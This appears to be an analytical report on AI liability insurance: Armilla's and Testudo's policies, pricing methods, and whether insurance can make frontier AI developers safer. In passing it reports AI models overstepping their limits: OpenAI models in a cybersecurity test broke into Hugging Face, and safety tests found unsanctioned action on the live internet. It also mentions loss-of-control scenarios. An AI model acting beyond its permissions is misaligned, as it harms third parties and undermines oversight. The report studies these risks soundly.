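When the policy pays, it covers legal defence, settlements and damages. Claims may concern financial loss, defamation, leaked secrets, property damage or mistakes by AI agents (systems that take actions such as placing orders). It also covers investigations and some fines under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

Armilla's public descriptions of the liability policy give few details of its exclusions. The warranty's list of exclusions is an unreliable guide to them, because the liability policy seems broader in places. In another of Armilla's examples, a lender's model misjudges applicants after a shift in its input data, and the policy pays the partner bank's claim. The warranty's data exclusion might well have ruled out that claim.

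On 21 January 2026 Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per organisation. The product page also lists a cap of $5 million per model, so a company with a single chatbot can recover at most $5 million. Armilla doesn't say whether customers who use the same model share that cap, as they shared the warranty's $3 million. If each customer has a separate cap, 20 customers could claim a total of $100 million for one fault.

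Chaucer and Armilla tried to settle which insurer pays when an incident involves both AI and a cyber-attack. Vanguard AI, which Chaucer announced on 10 February 2026, combines Chaucer's cyber and technology policy with Armilla's AI policy. Chaucer's policy covers breaches, ransomware, outages and failed technology services, with a cyber limit of $10 million. Armilla's policy covers bad outputs or actions by an AI system where no cyber event has occurred, with a limit of $25 million or more. For mixed incidents, rules set in advance divide the loss according to the harm.

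If an intruder alters a retailer's chatbot so that it quotes false prices, the cyber policy would presumably pay to clean up the network and the AI policy would pay customers' claims about the prices. This is a guess, since the announcement doesn't set out the rules. But a business with both policies is much less likely to find each insurer saying the other should pay. Chaucer has a stake in both, which should make it less inclined to start a dispute, though Armilla's other backers might not be as reluctant.

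### Testudo

Testudo launched its policy for American companies in January 2026 with a limit of $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*. By March, Atrium and QBE had joined Apollo in backing the policy, and the limit had risen to $9.25 million per insured.

Testudo's policy is for businesses that use generative AI and have revenue of up to $10 billion. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American insurance agents' association, the Big "I", Testudo said before the launch that it would turn away companies that develop or sell AI systems. Its reason was that technology errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a technology firm's product or service fails a client, already covers them. Armilla disagrees, and has built much of its business on AI vendors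 who find that insurance inadequate.

Testudo designed its cover to fill the gaps that Verisk's exclusions leave in general liability policies, so it includes bodily injury and property damage. It also covers financial loss from negligent errors and misstatements in AI outputs, and the published descriptions mention no minimum level of performance. *Generative AI Liability Insurance*, a page by the broker Founder Shield, gives an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy as an example of a covered claim. On that evidence, Testudo's policy suits the Air Canada case better than Armilla's. However, legal costs come out of the limit, so a $2 million defence would leave $7.25 million for damages.

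The three products would probably treat the same chatbot quite differently:

| What happens | Armilla's warranty | Armilla's liability policy | Testudo's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and a customer sues | Pays for the missed target, not the lawsuit | Pays | Pays if the error was negligent |
| Accuracy stays at 95% and a customer sues over one answer | Doesn't pay | Depends on the trigger | Pays if the error was negligent |
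| Accuracy falls and nobody sues | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

### Pricing from lawsuits or from tests

Testudo bases its prices on American lawsuits over generative AI, which it tracks daily to work out which uses lead to claims. It asks customers which model provider they rely on and what they use the model for. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross that it can quote within an hour. Armilla bases its prices on an assessment of the model instead. Ramakrishnan told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that the company can project a model's chance of failing without years of claims data.

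The expected cost of claims is the number of answers, times the error rate, times the share of errors that lead to a claim, times the cost of a claim. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers and is right 95 per cent of the time, with one error in 1,000 leading to a $20,000 claim, that is 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 × $20,000, or $100,000. Testing the model gives the error rate but can't show how many errors turn into claims. If the true share is one in 200, the expected cost is $500,000 with the same test score.

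Lawsuits provide evidence about the share and the cost, but they involve other companies, often concern older models, and omit disputes that never reached court. Testudo counted 137 per cent more generative AI cases in a year. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, so it doesn't show that a typical user's risk more than doubled. Testudo also promised customers no invasive audits, which leaves it more exposed to adverse selection, since a company that knows its chatbot is bad has the most reason to buy. The two methods may be converging, as Armilla now offers brokers its own litigation database.

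Neither company appears to have published the premium for its liability policy, how many policies it has sold or what claims it has paid. Armilla reports more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, but that figure doesn't count policies sold. The only public prices are in the 2024 warranty terms, which are for a different product. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either method works, and the syndicates may not know for some years.

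### Does AI need its own class of insurance?

Other insurers have added AI to the policies they already sell. On 25 June 2026, the specialist insurer CFC announced explicit AI wording in seven of its existing policies, including professional liability, technology errors and omissions, media and management liability (CFC, 2026). The new wording deals with hallucinations, AI-generated content and drift. CFC chose not to launch a standalone product because it regards AI as "an accelerant of existing risk", according to Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio*.

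Beazley has also addressed AI risk through existing types of insurance. Its 2026 endorsement applies to AI-related attacks, but would not help a firm whose AI tool got a figure wrong. In 2025 it joined Chubb and Munich Re in offering Google Cloud customers cyber insurance that explicitly covers AI, as described in National Law Review's *Affirmative Artificial Intelligence Insurance Coverages Emerge* (2025). This insurance can cover business lost when Google's services fail, which is an accumulation risk because every buyer uses the same provider.

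Lawyers who advise policyholders tend to agree with CFC. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) argues that many AI losses are traditional risks involving new technology, and that existing policies may already cover them. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) make a similar case for cyber insurance, though one of their examples, a data breach at T-Mobile through an API, is weak. They call the API a form of AI, but an API is an ordinary connection between computer programs.

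Existing policies can cover AI but pay very little for AI losses. A broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's policies, told the Financial Times that a $5 million technology policy might cap AI losses at $25,000, or 0.5 per cent of the limit. QBE, one of Testudo's backers, pays only about $250,000 under a $5 million cyber policy when criminals hijack a customer's language model to avoid usage charges, according to Life Insurance International. Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, said insurers are separating AI from older classes of insurance because those classes were never priced to absorb AI losses.

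Some evidence suggests demand for separate cover. In a survey of 600 businesses by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90 per cent said they would value generative AI insurance, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Contracts are better evidence, because survey answers do not commit respondents to buying anything. Armilla describes an AI voice company that could not complete a sale until it had insurance to show the customer, although Armilla benefits from reporting such cases.

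The history of cyber insurance supports the case for a separate class of AI cover. According to One80 Intermediaries' guide for brokers, older policies did not exclude cyber losses at first, but underwriters narrowed the cover and eventually excluded those losses. One80 expects AI to go the same way. So far this seems to be happening more slowly than some sellers predicted. Lewin-Smith expected 95 per cent of American insurers to adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, whereas Armilla says most of the AI exclusions insurers are exploring across traditional lines are not yet in force.

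Whether a business needs a standalone AI policy probably depends on what insurance it already has. An accounting firm with professional indemnity insurance would benefit more from a sentence confirming that it covers advice prepared with AI than from a second policy, which could lead to disputes with two insurers. A retailer or an airline may have no professional indemnity insurance, and its general liability insurance pays for injury and damage, not for a customer's purely financial loss. A standalone AI policy would fill that gap. The accounting firm would also need one if its insurer adopted an absolute AI exclusion.

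## Whether insurance can price frontier AI risk and make developers safer

Armilla and Testudo mostly insure businesses that use AI or build products on it, and neither advertises a limit above $25 million. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause much larger losses. Several researchers argue that insuring these developers would make them more careful.

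Insurance can make frontier AI developers safer only if insurers can estimate the risk, hold enough capital to pay for a very large loss, and sell cover on terms that make developers take more care than they would uninsured. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an insurer can profit from a risk for years without making any customer safer, which is roughly what critics say happened with cyber insurance.

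### What cover developers have

The best public figure is for OpenAI, which had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). One of the Financial Times's sources put the amount significantly lower, and all of them agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers broadly lacked enough capacity for model providers. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money instead, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks.

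Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic itself will pay. In its prospectus for a planned share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so this warning is weaker evidence than the OpenAI figure, but it supports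 the same conclusion.

Developers also limit their exposure by contract. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at 12 months of fees. (Gregory Allen wrote the paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems.) Such a cap doesn't limit claims from people who have no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no contract with OpenAI at the time. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote. The intrusion did little damage, but a worse one could leave a developer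 owing third parties more than it can pay.

### Why a developer might take too little care

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might cause, so damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that every frontier developer is judgment-proof for a bad enough accident. For scale, he cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

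Suppose an AI accident that would do $100 billion of damage has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would cut expected damage from $1 billion to $500 million a year, saving society more than it costs. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million a year to save $50 million.

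The measure lowers the yearly chance by half a percentage point, so it covers its $200 million cost once the developer has $40 billion at stake. That requires $30 billion of insurance on top of the developer's $10 billion of assets. If the premium equals the expected loss, the insurance costs $300 million a year without the measure and $150 million with it. The $150 million discount and the $50 million reduction in expected losses on the developer's own assets together equal the cost of the measure.

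| Money at stake | Yearly saving from the measure | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's assets, $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| Assets plus $300 million of cover, OpenAI's reported maximum | $51.5 million | No |
| Assets plus $30 billion of cover | $200 million | Breaks even |
| The full damage, $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The developer gets the discount only if its insurer can verify the measure and is willing to reward it. Otherwise the premium stays at $300 million and the developer is back to saving $50 million.

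On these numbers, the developer wouldn't buy the cover voluntarily either. After a $100 billion accident used up the $30 billion of insurance, the developer would still lose its own $10 billion, so its owners would be paying $300 million a year only to protect other people. The $10 billion should count everything the owners could lose, including future profits. A developer that investors value at hundreds of billions therefore has more reason to be careful than its cash alone would give it, although no company is worth $16 trillion.

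For smaller accidents, insurance could reduce safety. Suppose an accident would cause $5 billion in damage, again with a 1 per cent yearly chance, and a $20 million measure would halve the risk. An uninsured developer would adopt the measure because it cuts the expected loss by $25 million. If a policy covers the whole $5 billion and the premium doesn't depend on safety, the developer would save nothing by adopting the measure and would skip it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

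### The case for insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance makes a company safer overall when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. The worse the company's incentives were before it was insured, the more room there is for improvement. Trout expects the greatest benefit from insuring catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Developers already have some reason to protect customers, who can abandon a dangerous product, but other people don't have that leverage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI cover, though the research predates the job and AIUC didn't fund it.

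Insurers can reduce losses by charging safer customers less, leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting, refusing cover to anyone who doesn't meet a standard, and paying for safety research. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, uses fire insurance to explain why insurers might do more to reduce losses than their customers would. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. An insurer of several AI developers would likewise gain from safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals could use the results for free.

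The main precedent is the liability regime for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so they could claim only against the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure it. Including near misses is sensible because insurers could learn from them before a disaster.

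American nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model accidents. By the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while the latest government report put it at 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one incident every four years or one every 200 years. Trout finds that only the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude. This is good evidence that underwriters can estimate a rare risk from very little data. It applies only partly to AI, because a reactor runs for decades, whereas developers replace their leading models within months.

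Nuclear power is weaker evidence that private insurers can supply enough capital. They would not cover reactors at a price utilities could pay until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added government backing. It is also hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the large fall in serious incidents since then, because a federal regulator supervises every plant.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about capital. It argues that insurers could offer policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits in the billions of dollars, by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on eight things, including incident data, catastrophe models, standards and monitoring. Its 37 authors come from AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, the research organisation RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI, so many of them have a commercial interest in a bigger market. Specialist policies now cover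 at most about $50 million per customer. Limits would have to more than double every year to reach even $1 billion by 2030.

That forecast is for AI agents at work in the economy. For weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure collapse and loss of control over an AI system, the paper predicts that purpose-built arrangements will be necessary. Even if the forecast for 2030 is right, the developer in the invented example would still be well short of $30 billion.

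### Objections and replies

Insurers have little history of AI losses to work from, and those losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average means very little. The Geneva Association judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine traditional tests of insurability outright. CSIS's detailed account lists the three as maximum possible loss, average loss and hidden information, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

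Trout replies that every new risk begins without loss data and that an AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a reactor. Tests can yield useful information. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An underwriter would still have to guess how often such action happens outside tests and how much it would cost.

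Hidden information may be harder to overcome, since developers know far more about their models than insurers do. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the most dangerous ones. AIUC tries to address this by insuring only customers that pass an audit against AIUC's own standard, with outside tests every quarter. In a paper funded by Fathom, CSIS recommends that governments license independent verifiers, an idea Fathom developed.

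The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that a public body would supervise the verifiers and that insurers would still have their own money at risk. The second safeguard works only if insurers check the verifiers' work instead of simply accepting their certificates.

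Accumulation limits how much cover insurers will offer, because a developer's insurer may also cover hundreds of the developer's customers. Kalinich has said that insurers can't afford to have one provider's mistake turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Trout concedes that liability insurers also gain when fewer claims succeed, which lawyers may achieve more cheaply than engineers. After some cyber incidents, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability and disclosure rules, both of which Trout recommends, would reduce the benefit of hiding such findings.

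Finally, some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. The hypothetical $100 billion accident is roughly £75 billion, more than twice what members keep on deposit at Lloyd's for all classes of business combined. Trout replies that insurers can be useful here even if they can't spread the loss, because having a large sum at risk gives them a strong reason to model the danger and inspect the developer. That seems right for losses up to the policy limit. But an insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether the accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, which puts it in the same position as the judgment-proof developer.

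### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied the cyber insurance market in 2025 for lessons about AI, and concluded that insurers had largely failed as regulators. According to CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, but set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will do better with AI.

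CSIS accepts this verdict and blames missing infrastructure. Cyber underwriters couldn't see inside customers' systems, didn't pool data on incidents and never agreed on standards an auditor could check. Yet Allen also writes that underwriters' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity. Both claims could be true if insurers spread a checklist that did little to stop attacks, but such a checklist would be a poor model for insuring AI.

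Trout sees recent improvement in cyber insurance. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. These practices show that insurers set real conditions for cover, but not that customers suffer fewer breaches. Comparing insured and uninsured firms wouldn't easily show whether they do, because firms that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful, or more exposed, than the rest.

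Cyber insurance has a better record on pricing. Trout points out that it makes money, because crude facts such as a customer's size and industry predict losses well enough across a whole portfolio. A premium based on size alone would not reward a developer for adopting a safety measure, but it would make deploying more AI more expensive, which Trout thinks would usefully slow the race between developers. However, the profits are little evidence that insurers can price catastrophes, since the cyber market hasn't had one.

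Competition is probably the hardest problem in this record to avoid, because an underwriter who demands an expensive safety measure can lose the customer to one who doesn't. This is a reason to take seriously proposals to change who insures developers, or whether developers have a choice.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals repairs a different failure:

| Remedy | What it repairs | Main weakness |
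|---|---|---|
| Mandatory cover | Developers don't insure losses they could never pay | Nobody may be willing to sell it |
| Developers' mutual | Insurers compete by relaxing terms, and rivals underfund shared research | Developers would be policing themselves |
| Government reinsurance | Private capital is too small | It can become a subsidy |
| Shared residual liability | One developer's assets are too small | Rivals must be able to monitor each other |
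| Catastrophe bonds | Insurers' capital is too small | The market would start very small |
| Government-run loss scenarios | Insurers haven't estimated the damage | They don't supply a probability |

Trout would combine the first two. A narrow mandate would require cover only for catastrophes and encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, Trout would have the government push insurers into a joint company that had to offer the cover. The mandate would bar captives owned by a single developer, since these bring in no outsider to check on the owner. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026), proposes that the mutual enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. A mutual with no competitor needn't relax its terms to win business, but a few companies racing each other might find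 it easier to agree on low standards than on high ones.

Friedman's shared residual liability needs no insurer. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay, the other developers must pay the rest, with riskier companies owing more. Suppose five developers each have $10 billion. The invented accident now puts $50 billion at stake, and the safety measure saves the five developers $250 million a year, more than it costs. The developer that has to adopt the measure still saves only $50 million, but its rivals save $200 million, so they have reason to press it to act or to help pay for the measure. However, they would need to know a good deal about its safety work, which competitors tend to keep secret, and the accident would bankrupt all five developers.

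Government reinsurance would cover losses beyond what private money can pay. As CSIS describes it, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then government cover. These layers follow the Price-Anderson model, which CSIS prefers to the American terrorism insurance programme of 2002, which the report describes as working like a subsidy. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) also proposes three layers, but its industry pool pays for smaller, recurring losses and the government covers rare disasters. That would leave developers with less of their own money at risk in the accidents that matter most.

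Any such scheme also has to define a catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in claims.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds whose interest falls as a developer's safety score improves. It assumes that the expected loss is 2 per cent a year and that investors would want another four to six times that for the uncertainty, for a total of 10 to 14 per cent a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover, perhaps growing to $3 billion to $5 billion.

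These high prices would give developers a stronger incentive to be safe. With the invented accident's 1 per cent chance, the same formula gives a price of 5 to 7 per cent, and halving the chance saves 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the cover each year. The developer would then need only about $4 billion to $6 billion of cover, instead of $30 billion, for the $200 million measure to pay for itself. This assumes that investors can verify the measure and that their charge for uncertainty falls in proportion to the risk. The second assumption is doubtful when the uncertainty is about the risk estimate itself. It is also hard to decide when the cover should pay out. Waiting for a court to award damages is slow, while a technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, may produce payouts that don't match the harm.

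The cheapest proposal would help insurers estimate their losses from an AI catastrophe. Once a year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires most insurers that sell terrorism cover to calculate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They estimate that the terrorism programme spends $4 million to $7 million a year and that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 in Lloyd's own scenario exercises in 2023. The exercise would estimate the damage from an event, but insurers would still have to judge how likely the event is.

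A shared database of AI incidents could help with that, at least for the more common failures. CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* both propose a voluntary, anonymous one, modelled on the system through which American pilots report near misses. CSIS would add compulsory reports of severe incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators mandate standard data collection. All three support collecting such data, though they agree on little else.

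### Where Lloyd's syndicates could take part

Lloyd's would fit most naturally into the private layer. Twenty-five syndicates could share a $500 million policy by taking $20 million each. Syndicates could also reinsure a developers' mutual or a captive, and pass some of that risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The Chaucer and Axis syndicates already insure AI systems that Armilla has tested. QBE, which backs Testudo, contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

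The Corporation could run a version of the Treasury's exercise without waiting for a government. It could add the failure of a widely used AI model to its compulsory disaster scenarios, counting claims from the developer and its customers together. If the usual ceiling on losses applied, a syndicate allowed to lose £33 million after reinsurance would use up nearly half of that by paying a $20 million share of the developer's policy, before any customer claimed.
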